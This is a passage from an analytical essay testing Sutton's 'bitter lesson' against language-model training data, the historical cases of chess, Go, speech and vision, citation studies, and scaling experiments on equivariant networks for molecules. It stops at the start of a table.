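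Patel also gave the best argument against his own side, which is mainly about how language models use compute, not where their data came from. Developers use most of a model's compute to run it for users, and the model learns nothing during that time. If the bitter lesson means finding methods that make the best use of compute, a method that uses less than half of its compute to learn is a poor example.

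Other defenders rejected Sutton's distinctions. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the claims that language models have no goals and that feedback from digital systems doesn't count, because he thought they departed from the ordinary meaning of the words. His objection is reasonable for models that developers have trained to find correct proofs, and Sutton conceded in the interview that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But a model can have goals and still depend on human data, so even if Mowshowitz is right, that doesn't make language models an example of the lesson.

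### Synthetic text, ratings and practice tasks

Much of what developers now use for training is hard to classify as either knowledge that designers put into a network or knowledge that the network learns from data.

Synthetic text is text that one model writes to train another. More compute produces more of it, as with the games a chess program generates, but Rogers argues that the model that wrote it learned from people. In her talk she allows that synthetic text can improve form, for instance by supplying more examples of summaries, but says that the facts in them must keep coming from people. Her argument is convincing for news or customs, which computation alone cannot reveal. It does not hold for mathematics, where AlphaProof's 100 million proofs were new and a program could check them. Rogers limits her conclusion to subjects in which human knowledge is a large part of what the model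 has to learn, so AlphaProof's result does not contradict it.

Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because, he argues, any program that generates it describes a world far smaller than the real one. Khurram Javed, his former student, asks who decides which synthetic data is good. When the interviewer suggested that the model's own error could decide, Javed asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big AI companies went on vacation. His question is a useful test of whether the supply still depends on people, whatever its origin. Synthetic data could pass this test later if models learned to choose and produce it without supervision.

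With preference ratings, people compare two answers, and developers train a second network to predict their choice. The network gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the network predicts that about 88 percent of people will prefer A. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. The raters' knowledge entered the system as data, but the scoring network does the same job as a hand-written chess evaluation, which people generally count as built-in knowledge. A rule based only on how the knowledge entered would count the chess evaluation as built-in knowledge but not the scoring network.

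Silver and Sutton instead object to "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, because the system can then never learn a better strategy whose value the expert doesn't recognise. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, but someone who eats the cake and says it was good is reporting a consequence, which Silver and Sutton count as experience even though it comes from a person. The classification also depends on the system's goal. A user's thumbs-up for a chatbot's medical advice is a consequence if the aim was to please the user, but a prejudgement if the aim was to cure the illness.

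Practice tasks are even harder to classify. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments in which a model learns to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. The model learns by trial and error, as Sutton recommends, but people chose the skill, built the environment and decided what counts as success. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who points to the billions of dollars paid to doctors and other experts to write questions and example answers. Millidge compares this to the era of expert systems, programs that ran on rules taken from specialists.

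People also invented chess and programmed its rules, and nobody says this means AlphaZero relied on human knowledge of how to play. But one chess program supplies unlimited practice at all of chess, while an Excel environment teaches only Excel, and the next piece of software may need another environment. Javed makes the same complaint about simulators for self-driving cars, arguing that engineers do part of the car's learning when they keep correcting the simulator wherever it differs from real roads.

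### Four ways to draw the line

Each way of defining built-in knowledge gives a different verdict on language models:

| What counts as built-in knowledge | Text from the web | Synthetic text | Preference ratings | Practice tasks | Verdict on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What designers fix in the network | No | No | No | No | They confirm the thesis |
| Anything that comes from people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One knowledge-based method beat another |
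| Human judgement that no outcome has tested | Mostly | Yes, unless something checks it | Yes, if given in advance | No, if the check is sound | Mixed, and more favourable as training on outcomes grows |
| Whatever takes more human work to increase | Yes | The choice of it, for now | Yes | Yes, for now | They confirm it until the text runs out |

The definition in the top row is the easiest to apply, but it would let a company hire ten thousand experts to write down everything they know and call the result a general method. If anything that comes from people counts as built-in human knowledge, then the fact that language models overtook hand-written grammars doesn't support the thesis, and their continued lead is evidence against it.

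The definition in the bottom row is closest to Sutton's reasoning. When the Sequoia interviewer suggested that Sutton wanted algorithms that scale with computation rather than with data, Sutton corrected this to "rather than scaling with human input." His argument always rested on computation getting cheaper, and experts' time does not get cheaper in the same way. This definition is also measurable, because a company could record how many hours of expert work went into each new model and how much the model improved. Progress would still depend on human input if equal gains kept requiring as much expert work or more, but not if the hours fell towards zero while the gains continued.

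The answer could change even if the learning algorithm stays the same. One reader of Patel's December essay imagined a large group of AI agents that notices which skills it lacks, builds its own practice environments and trains in them. The same kind of environment that counts as human input today would then be a product of compute.

### Putting a date on the forecast

In July 2026, Sutton left the startup Keen Technologies and founded Oak Lab with Javed to build agents that learn from experience (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In a Chinese interview that month, he said he expects that within eight years, or by July 2034, the industry will accept learning from experience as widely as it accepts language models now (Jin, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*).

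Acceptance is a poor measure, however, because companies already train language models on outcomes and could say they accept it today. Silver and Sutton's prediction that experience will dwarf human data is easier to check, since one can compare the quantities. But the prediction could come true for a language model that first read the internet and then practised for years, which Patel expects to happen.

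Javed has made this ambiguity worse. He told Sequoia Capital that developers can do "as much pre-training as we want", and that he objects to models that stop learning once people start using them. He would train a new foundation model from scratch, using algorithms that let it keep learning, but he did not rule out human text. If such a model succeeded, Sutton could credit learning from experience, and Patel could say that human text had been the right place to start.

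A fair test would have to exclude that case. Sutton could predict, for example, that by July 2034 a system trained without any human-written text, except what it encounters while doing its work, will outperform every system that began with a large collection of such text. The agreed tasks should include some that depend on language and some that don't, since a robot's success at climbing would be little evidence about language models. The two sides would also have to decide how to treat early failures. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, which is a reason to be patient with Oak Lab in 2028 but not in 2034. Sutton's forecast would have failed if the best system at the deadline had started with human text, however much it had later learned from experience.

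## Whether the historical cases support the thesis

The four historical cases in Sutton's essay can already be checked, unlike his forecast about language models, which nobody can score before 2034. He describes each case in a paragraph and cites no sources. The people who built the systems left much longer accounts, which only partly fit his four observations.

### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. More speed lets a program look further ahead, but with diminishing returns. If a program considers about six replies at every turn, running it on a machine 100 times faster lets it look only two or three turns deeper.

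Deep Blue used a great deal of human chess knowledge to judge the position at the end of each line of play. Nielsen takes an example from an account by three of its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu. A rook is worth more when no pawn blocks its file. Deep Blue gave the rook about half that bonus if the blocking pawn could capture an enemy pawn and so move to another file. The builders considered this rule critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Many of Deep Blue's roughly 8,000 features came from experts' study of games that its predecessors had lost.

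Deep Blue's designers put chess knowledge ahead of chip speed, which Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, called secondary but still important. Each chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The team could have used better technology to make it much faster, but thought this too risky in the time left before the match. Sutton argues that time spent on knowledge takes away from time spent on computation. Deep Blue's designers faced that choice, and they won the match after favouring knowledge.

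Kasparov had beaten an earlier Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. For the rematch, IBM more than doubled the number of chips and also redesigned the evaluation, so the two results can't show which change led to Deep Blue's win. Experts have disagreed about the wider history. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) credits the success of game programs to a better understanding of the problems, new algorithms and faster hardware. *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program* (Fogel, Hays and colleagues, 2004) attributes progress in chess mainly to faster hardware, along with straightforward software optimization. Running old programs on new machines, and new programs on old machines, would help to separate the effects of hardware and software.

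AlphaZero is a cleaner case, because it had no hand-made features. In the main match that DeepMind reported in 2018, it won 155 games against the conventional program Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839, a score of 57.45 percent. Chess players convert such scores into a difference in Elo rating, d, with the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

AlphaZero's score corresponds to a lead of about 52 rating points. That is a clear win, but not obviously the "large margin" that Sutton claims for general methods. However, frequent draws keep rating differences small at this level. AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Most of its computation took place during training, when thousands of Google's chips generated games for it to learn from.

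Stockfish's developers began using a neural network to judge positions in 2020, but they kept their search, which volunteers refine by hand, testing each change in thousands of games. Under one of its rules, the search stops examining a position if the side to move would be comfortably ahead even after skipping a turn. The rule works because having the move in chess is nearly always an advantage, and it fails in the rare positions where every move does harm. For several years after they began this change, Stockfish regularly beat Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, in the finals of the main computer championship. Neural networks had replaced human knowledge in the evaluation, as Sutton would expect, but the search still relied on it.

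### Go

Go fits Sutton's account best. In the 1990s, Go programs relied on hand-written patterns and lost to good amateurs. From 2006, programmers got much better results by having the computer play out many partly random games from each position.

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1. It had first learned to predict human players' moves in about 30 million positions from their games, then improved by playing against itself. Its inputs included hand-made features, such as the number of free points next to a group of stones.

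AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started from random play and received only the rules and the positions of the stones. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It ran on four of Google's TPU chips during play, while the older version used 48. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat the stronger AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. DeepMind rated the larger AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, Master at 4,858 and the version that played Lee at 3,739. By the formula above, the 327-point gap between the larger AlphaGo Zero and Master predicts a score of 87 percent, close to the actual 89 percent.

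Master is the more informative opponent. It learned much as AlphaGo Zero did, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made features. Its defeat is some evidence that human knowledge had become a handicap rather than just unnecessary. This evidence is inconclusive because the match doesn't separate the effect of the human games from the effect of the features.

DeepMind also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games alone. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one overtook it in playing strength within a day, as Sutton describes general methods doing. The human-trained network never went on to practise against itself, so the experiment showed the limits of imitation alone but did not test whether imitation is a bad way to start.

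AlphaGo Zero still used the Go board's symmetry under rotation and reflection. AlphaZero dropped this assumption and won 61 percent of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

### Speech

Sutton's third case, speech recognition, begins with a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In 1971 a study group chaired by the AI researcher Allen Newell set five-year goals. A system should handle connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences. The group recommended using many more sources of knowledge, at six levels from raw sound to meaning.

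Sutton sets such knowledge against newer statistical methods, based on hidden Markov models, and writes that the statistical methods won. A hidden Markov model treats speech as the audible result of a hidden sequence of states, such as the successive sounds in a word. One set of probabilities, a(s, s′), gives the chance that state s′ follows state s. Another, b(s, x), gives the chance that state s produces the sound measurement x. The probability of a path through the states is the product of its steps,

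P = a(s₀, s₁) · b(s₁, x₁) · a(s₁, s₂) · b(s₂, x₂) · …,

and the recognizer looks for the path with the highest P. Programmers can estimate both sets of probabilities from recordings instead of writing them by hand.

Dragon, which James Baker developed at Carnegie Mellon University and first demonstrated in April 1974, worked on this principle. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy compared it with the university's earlier Hearsay-I, in which separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning exchanged guesses. Averaged over a range of tasks, Dragon got 51 percent of sentences wrong and Hearsay-I 69 percent, but Dragon was 5 to 10 times slower. These results match Sutton's description of statistical methods that computed more and did better. On one task, recognizing spoken chess moves, however, Hearsay-I could use the board position to reject senseless interpretations, and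 after careful training for that task it got only 21 percent of sentences wrong.

The system that met DARPA's goals in 1976 was a third one from Carnegie Mellon, called Harpy. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, reproduce the final results:

| System | Sentences misunderstood | Million computer instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 |
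| Hearsay-II | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy and Hearsay-II were given the same test. HWIM's grammar was harder, allowing an average of 196 words at each point in a sentence, against 33 for Harpy's. Even so, Harpy did not win by using more computation than its rivals.

Harpy also contained a lot of human knowledge. It had a grammar of the permitted sentences, a graph of the possible pronunciations of each word, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. A program took 13 hours to compile all this into one network of 15,000 nodes, in which every complete path was a permitted sentence. To recognize speech, Harpy worked through the network from left to right and kept only the paths whose scores were close to the best so far, a technique called beam search. It typically matched about 3 percent of the nodes.

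Harpy took the idea of a single network from Dragon. *The Harpy speech recognition system* (Lowerre, 1976) explains that Harpy left out the transition probabilities. If a stretch of sound could be "tell" or "till" and the grammar allowed both, a model with those probabilities could favour the word that was more common at that point, while Harpy had to go by the sound. Harpy still involved some learning, since its designers used semi-automatic methods to derive pronunciations and sound templates from recordings.

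Erman and colleagues gave three likely reasons why Harpy beat Hearsay-II. It was efficient enough to search more possibilities, so it was less likely to discard the right one early. It had better rules for the joins between words. And its designers had tested and tuned it much more, partly because it needed so little computation to run. Sutton could cite the first reason as evidence for search, but the second is an improvement in human knowledge. Reddy called speech one of the few examples in AI where adding knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate.

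Whether statistics won in 1976 depends partly on which of Reddy's descriptions one uses. Soon after the competition, he wrote that the systems after Dragon did not use the Markov model. By 1980, he and his co-authors were calling Harpy's network a Markov network. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) grouped Harpy with Dragon as a system built on hidden Markov processes. The later description is partly justified, because a network that treats all permitted transitions alike is still a simple Markov model. But it presents Harpy, which combined linguistic rules with search, as an early victory for statistics.

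Sutton is right that statistical methods won, but they did so more than a decade after the competition he cites. Huang, Baker and Reddy describe the change as just beginning in 1976. According to Erman and colleagues, IBM was then doing research that relied little on grammar or knowledge of the task, but outside DARPA's programme. In 1987, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx-I, which used hidden Markov models, showed that a system could recognize speech from people it had not been trained on. In 1990, Picone's *Continuous Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* described a general move from heuristic to statistical methods. Sphinx-I's successor had the best accuracy in DARPA's 1992 evaluation.

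The later history of speech recognition also contains some evidence that built-in knowledge can hinder a system. For about 30 years, engineers reworked the sound spectrum before recognition, often to imitate human hearing. This improved the statistical systems of the time even though it discarded information. Huang, Baker and Reddy report that once researchers had deep neural networks, they went back to more basic spectra so that the networks could learn better features. However, researchers kept other parts of the old design, and trained the new networks to recognize the same states that engineers had defined for their hidden Markov models.

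### Vision

Sutton lists SIFT among the discarded methods of computer vision. SIFT, or scale-invariant feature transform, which the computer scientist David Lowe published in 1999, finds distinctive points in a picture and records how brightness changes around each one. It divides the area around a point into a 4-by-4 grid and measures the changes in eight directions in each square, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. It measures these directions relative to the dominant one at that point, so the numbers stay nearly the same if someone rotates the picture.

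By 2010, the leading systems in the ImageNet contest fed features that people had designed into a classifier that learned from labelled pictures. The winning error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. The best system of this kind did no better in 2012, when the convolutional network AlexNet won by a wide margin. Gains from hand-designed features seemed to have levelled off, although three contests make a short record. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) attributes the breakthrough to a combination of factors, including a huge set of labelled pictures, better network designs and graphics chips.

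This case gives no evidence that the old features did harm. Testing that would have required comparing two versions of AlexNet, one with SIFT features as an extra input and one without. Sutton also overstated the change when he wrote that "all this is discarded", because COLMAP, a widely used program from 2016 that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs, relied on SIFT to find the same point in different pictures.

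### The four observations, case by case

| Case | Designers built in knowledge | It helped at first | Gains levelled off, and it then held systems back | Scaled-up search or learning broke through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Holds | Holds | Evaluation levelled off; harm unclear | Partly in 1997, clearly with AlphaZero |
| Go | Holds | Holds | Holds, with some evidence of harm | Holds |
| Speech | Holds | Holds | Holds over decades, with some evidence of harm | Holds, but long after the DARPA competition |
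| Vision | Holds | Probably holds | Levelled off; harm untested | Holds, with convolution built in |

Four successes cannot establish the second observation, that knowledge *always* helps in the short term. If knowledge had hurt a project from the start, researchers would probably have abandoned the project and published little about it.

Sutton's fourth observation describes the winner as an "opposing" approach. AlphaGo Zero fits that description, but Deep Blue and Harpy do not, because their designers added both knowledge and search. A defender can still correctly say that both systems searched more than their rivals did, but that is a weaker claim than Sutton's.

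### What citations can show

Yousefi and Collins looked for the bitter lesson in a much larger body of work. They randomly sampled 200 papers a year, from 2005 to 2024, at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) read each title and abstract and scored the paper from 0 to 10 on five criteria: learning rather than engineering, search rather than hand-made heuristics, scaling with computation, generality, and reliance on fundamental principles rather than imitation of human or biological intelligence. The models agreed fairly well on the first four criteria but hardly at all on the fifth.

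Average scores for learning and scaling rose over the two decades, most steeply from 2015 to 2020. Scores for search did not rise similarly, even though search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends.

For each year, Yousefi and Collins then compared the total score, out of 50, with the logarithm of the number of citations. The link was strongest for papers from 2015, when the score explained 17 percent of the variation and each extra point was associated with about 15 percent more citations. They conclude that agreement with the bitter lesson came to predict citations better over time, but their figures do not show a steady increase. The score usually explained less than 5 percent of the variation before 2015, and its share fell again after 2017, to 0.2 percent for papers from 2021 and 9 percent for those from 2024. When they entered the five scores separately, higher scores for search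 were associated with fewer citations in every year from 2016 to 2021. They warn against reading much into any single score, because the five overlap.

Citation counts don't show which methods perform best. Researchers cite a paper when they use it, argue with it or find it fashionable. If they believe in the bitter lesson, they will cite work that follows it whether or not that work performs better. A test would need the error rates of competing methods at several amounts of compute, which abstracts rarely include.

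The scores may also reflect hindsight. The language models' prompt stated that the most effective approaches in the long run are those that exploit computation, and their training data included text written after many of the winning approaches were known. In an example that Yousefi and Collins print, a model gives the original transformer paper 8 out of 10 for search, reasoning that attention can count as a form of search. Hill made the same argument when he explained the transformer's success.

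### Which cases belong in the record

A random sample of papers at least avoids handpicked examples. Sutton's four cases leave out operating systems, pocket calculators and integer factorization, which Nielsen would count. Programmers now use language models to write a good deal of software, but the result is still ordinary code, and a calculator still adds numbers by rules that people understand.

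Factorization shows how much human insight can be worth. The crudest way to split a 250-digit number N into primes is to try every divisor up to its square root, which takes about 10^125 divisions. The number field sieve, a product of modern number theory, has an estimated cost of

e^(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

or roughly 10^24 steps for a number of that size. Mathematicians thus reduced the work by a factor of about 10^101. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of only about 34 million in 50 years. The sieve does exploit computation, and people run it on large numbers of machines. But they found the mathematics behind it themselves, without scaling up search or learning to do so.

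Excluding a problem from the historical cases as "not AI" is fair only if the definition of AI does not depend on which methods succeeded. Reasoning about mathematics and playing chess both seemed to require intelligence before programs could do them.

Lattice field theory is harder to exclude, because its researchers use deep learning. They calculate how particles such as quarks behave by dividing space and time into a grid. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who considers some of these problems nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning unless designers build in the known symmetries. Cranmer thought that learning without them might take exponentially more data and compute. This is an expert's impression, not a measurement, but it concerns the choice Sutton's essay is about, between building in human knowledge and relying on general methods that use more compute.

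When the cases are chosen also matters. In 1980, Erman and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from the history of AI. They wrote that early researchers had tried general methods that worked in any domain, such as the General Problem Solver of 1957, but that more recent successes, such as the medical program Mycin, had shown that powerful problem solvers depend on extensive knowledge of their domain. Someone writing then could have listed four cases in which general methods lost. Sutton would reply that the long run had not arrived, and for speech he would have been right, but a critic today can also say that the long run has not arrived for Sutton's examples.

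The General Problem Solver is also hard to assign to one side. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes its method as simulating how a person would solve a problem. The program was general across domains, but its designers had built in how they thought people think, which is what Sutton warns against.

One could choose cases without regard to their outcomes by taking every problem in the table of contents of a 1980 AI textbook, including planning, theorem proving and medical diagnosis, and following each to the present. Researchers who did not know the results would classify the main competing methods for each problem from technical descriptions. Others would record how the methods compared after 5, 10 and 20 years, how much data and compute each had used, and whether the leader was a hybrid. They would also have to look for general methods that were scaled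 up without success, since people rarely cite those failures as lessons. The study would count problems on which the knowledge-based method still leads as undecided, rather than dropping them or assuming that general methods will eventually win.

The sample would also have to be much larger than four. If general methods won only 47 percent of such contests, they would still win all four in a random sample about 5 percent of the time. So four wins out of four would not rule out, at the usual 5 percent significance level, that general methods lose more often than they win. Twenty wins out of 20 would rule out any win rate below about 86 percent. Both calculations assume that the contests are independent, but Sutton's are not. The same company won at Go and then at chess with closely related programs, and deep neural networks transformed speech recognition and computer vision within a few years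 of each other.

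## Whether built-in structure changes how fast models improve with compute

Counting historical contests can't show why one side won, because the rival programs differed in dozens of ways at once. In an experiment, researchers can train two networks that differ only in whether a known structure is built in, repeat the comparison at many compute budgets, and see whether the gap between their errors closes. The molecule team whose project a reviewer rejected could have settled much of the argument this way, and several groups have now run something close to this experiment.

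### A rotated molecule

Rotating a water molecule doesn't change its energy, but the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Just as convolution is equivariant to shifts, a network that predicts forces is equivariant to rotations if its predictions always rotate with the molecule, whatever the network's weights. An ordinary network that takes the atoms' coordinates as input has no such guarantee, and has to learn from examples that a rotated molecule is still the same molecule.

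Designers can guarantee equivariance by restricting the calculations a network may do. A simple version computes the force on atom i as

Fᵢ = Σⱼ s(dᵢⱼ) · (xᵢ − xⱼ),

where xᵢ is the atom's position, dᵢⱼ is its distance from atom j, and s is a function that the network learns. Rotating the molecule leaves every distance unchanged, so s keeps the same values. But each arrow xᵢ − xⱼ rotates, so their sum rotates too. The network gets this right before it has seen a single example.

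The formula is too simple for real chemistry, because the force between two atoms can depend on where the others are. Designers therefore add angles, or describe in more detail how each atom's neighbours are arranged around it. They rank these descriptions by order. A quantity of order ℓ takes 2ℓ + 1 numbers, so order 0 is a single number and order 1 is a vector with three components. Higher orders capture finer detail about direction.

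Data augmentation is another way to supply the same knowledge. Designers leave the network unrestricted but train it on randomly rotated copies of the molecules.

If the bitter lesson holds, the ordinary network should have the steeper slope and eventually catch up. Equal slopes would mean that building in knowledge neither makes progress level off nor gets in its way. A steeper slope for the equivariant network would mean that the knowledge becomes more valuable as compute grows, the opposite of Sutton's third observation.

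Equal slopes are a natural guess. Suppose that building in a symmetry is worth as much as having k times the data. An error of B·D^(−β), where D is the amount of data, then becomes

B·(kD)^(−β) = k^(−β) · B·D^(−β).

The error is smaller by a constant factor, and the slope is the same as before.

### Colliding objects

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 400,000 short simulated scenes, each with three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide. A network received the objects' positions at two moments and had to predict their positions at the next. One network was a standard transformer. The other was a transformer that stores positions, directions and rotations in blocks of 16 numbers, with fixed rules that make its output turn, shift or reflect along with the scene.

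The team trained both at budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOPs, and the equivariant transformer had roughly half the error of the ordinary one throughout. The fitted curves were 1.03·C^(−0.268) for the ordinary transformer and 0.14·C^(−0.236) for the equivariant one. The 95 percent ranges for the two slopes, 0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267, overlap almost entirely.

Taken literally, the curves show the gap shrinking slightly, from a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest. They would cross near 10^27 FLOPs, about twice the compute of the largest known training run for any model. But that crossing point is 100 million times the largest budget in the experiment, and the slopes are uncertain enough that the curves might never cross. A constant gap fits the data about as well as one that closes very slowly.

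The equivariant transformer's lead may also be smaller in training time than in operation counts. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and they note that two models with the same count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten. The equivariant transformer uses many small operations, which ran inefficiently on their chips. At the ordinary transformer's slope, halving its error takes about 13 times as much compute. If the equivariant transformer ran ten times slower, most of its advantage would disappear for anyone who pays for compute by the hour, though better software might recover it.

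In a second experiment, the team fixed the budget at 10^18 FLOPs and varied the amount of distinct training data by a factor of 100,000. When data were scarce, the equivariant transformer did far better than the ordinary one, but augmenting the data with rotated copies closed the gap if the ordinary transformer went through the data enough times. When data were plentiful, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer kept its lead. So augmentation can make up for scarce data, but it does not help an ordinary network learn more from each unit of compute.

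The ordinary transformer also had human knowledge built in. In both networks, half of the attention heads (units that each compute attention separately) were restricted to information within a single object. Both networks also moved each object as a rigid whole, which substantially improved the results in early tests. Brehmer and colleagues say that networks designed specifically for rigid-body simulation do better than either of theirs.

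### Steeper slopes for molecules

A year later, a study of molecules found that the gap widened. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) used 34 million molecules from Open Molecules 2025, a public dataset of energies and forces that chemists had calculated from quantum mechanics. These calculations are slow, so a network that can predict their results is useful for simulating drugs and materials.

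They compared four networks in which each atom repeatedly collects information from the atoms near it. One had no built-in knowledge of rotation. The other three respected rotation exactly but described directions in different ways:

| Network | How it represents directions | Slope | Error removed by ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw coordinate differences | 0.142 | 28% |
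| EGNN | Arrows (order 1) | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances, and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | Finer descriptions, up to order 4 | 0.403 | 60% |

With compute C in PFLOPs (units of 10^15 operations), the fitted error is 0.928·C^(−0.142) for the unconstrained network and 0.703·C^(−0.403) for eSEN. Dividing the first by the second gives

ratio = 1.32 · C^0.261.

At 1 PFLOP, the unconstrained network's error is therefore 1.3 times eSEN's. The ratio rises to about 6.5 at about 440 PFLOPs, the compute used in the largest unconstrained run, and to 8 at 1,000 PFLOPs, which is slightly outside the tested range. eSEN matches the largest unconstrained run with about 4.3 PFLOPs, a hundredth of the compute.

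If eSEN uses C PFLOPs, the unconstrained network needs about 7·C^2.8 PFLOPs to match it. That is a lot more compute, but less than the exponential increase that Cranmer suspected in lattice field theory. The two estimates need not conflict, because some symmetries in lattice field theory apply separately at every grid point, so a larger grid has more of them, while a molecule has the same three ways to rotate however many atoms it contains.

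In the same results, GemNet-OC has a lower error than eSEN at 1 PFLOP, but eSEN overtakes it at about 12 PFLOPs. A lab that compared the two only at the smallest scale would have picked the wrong one. The bitter lesson warns against this mistake, but here the model that does better with more compute, eSEN, has a lot of specialised geometry built in.

Several checks support the difference in slopes. Slow software did not change the ranking, which was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in GPU hours instead of operations. Raising the highest order in eSEN from 2 to 4, with the rest of the design unchanged, made its slope steeper. The advantage also persisted on a more varied set of four million molecules that included metal complexes and pieces of biological molecules.

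Other ways to supply the symmetry did not have the same effect. Adding a penalty for predictions that failed to rotate properly multiplied the compute needed for training by six and left the slope with compute unchanged. Averaging the trained network's predictions over 32 rotations lowered its error only a little. In a test that reused 1 percent of the data 100 times, augmentation kept the unconstrained network from memorizing the examples, but its slope stayed at about 0.14.

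It is less clear that symmetry itself explains the steeper slopes. EGNN respects rotation as exactly as eSEN does, yet its slope is only slightly steeper than the unconstrained network's. The average molecule in the data has about 27 atoms, or 81 coordinates, and fixing its orientation removes only three of them. If slopes were inversely proportional to the number of coordinates, as one theory of scaling suggests, removing three would raise the slope from 0.142 to about 0.147. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that the effect they found is too large for this explanation. Most of the gain seems to come from eSEN's detailed way of describing directions, which is also human design but is distinct from the assumption that molecules can rotate.

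The study was small by industry standards. Each model had to fit on one graphics chip with 40 gigabytes of memory, so the unconstrained network had at most 79 million weights and eSEN fewer than 4 million. The fits assume that no network's error has a floor. The comparison also leaves out the plain transformer, the most obvious general method. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried one that took in the atoms' coordinates, with nothing built in to mark which atoms were neighbours, but dropped it because it stopped improving early in training.

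### Transformers without built-in geometry

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, have since trained a plain transformer on the same collection of molecules. They used a language model's design without its position encoding and gave it the atoms' types and coordinates. They first trained it to predict rounded values, much as a language model predicts tokens, and then to predict exact energies and forces. The second stage was also unstable at times, and after a failure they resumed with smaller training steps. So the plain transformer that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh dropped may have failed because of how they trained it, rather than because the task requires built-in geometry.

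Kreiman and colleagues compared a transformer with a billion weights to a version of eSEN with 6 million. They trained both models on the same four million molecules, using about 10^20 FLOPs for each. On new kinds of molecules, the transformer's average energy error was 9 percent lower than eSEN's (118 millielectronvolts against 130), but its force error was 41 percent higher (18.4 units against 13.0). The transformer also trained faster despite its size, because current chips and software suit transformers well.

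If the curves for the unconstrained network and eSEN continued to this budget, eSEN's error would be about 25 times smaller. The near tie is strong evidence against that forecast, but it doesn't refute it. The transformer is a different kind of network, and both models were trained on the same four million molecules many times over, so a lack of data or weights may have limited the small eSEN long before compute did. The result also doesn't show which model improves faster with compute, because they were compared at only one budget. The transformer's error was still falling predictably at a billion weights.

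The transformer had also learned some of the structure that designers usually build in. In its early layers, attention between two atoms fell roughly with the square of the distance between them and was weak beyond 6 to 12 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which is about where designers of other networks set the cutoff for neighbouring atoms. When the researchers rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it almost exactly. This is good evidence for Sutton's claim that a general method can discover such regularities for itself, although the researchers helped with rotation by training the transformer on rotated copies.

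Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, moved the symmetry from the network into the training goal. They trained a second, small network T to predict how a rotation changes the transformer's internal description of a molecule, and penalised the difference

‖f(rotated molecule) − T(rotation, f(molecule))‖²,

where f is the internal description. With a million molecules, this reduced the force error to 255 units, compared with 600 for augmentation alone. With four million, it still gave better forces, but the two methods were about equal on energies.

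After much longer training, Elhag and colleagues' largest transformer had a force error of 14.7, compared with 13.0 for the small eSEN and 6.8 for a medium-sized one. On energy per atom, the transformer beat the small eSEN but not the medium one. Elhag and colleagues report how fast the models run but do not match the models' training compute, so these scores show only that a transformer can come close to the equivariant networks. In the longer runs, they also gave the transformer the distances between atoms, which do not change under rotation, so the input supplied part of the geometry.

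The best-known case of removing equivariance is AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 program for predicting the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit from equivariance and chose an ordinary network with augmentation. This agrees with the forecast that people will need to know less about proteins to build such systems. But it was a design choice at one scale, so it gives no slope to compare with the others. AlphaFold 3 also kept a good deal of biology, including comparisons between a protein and its evolutionary relatives.

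| Comparison | Matched training compute? | Result |
|---|---|---|
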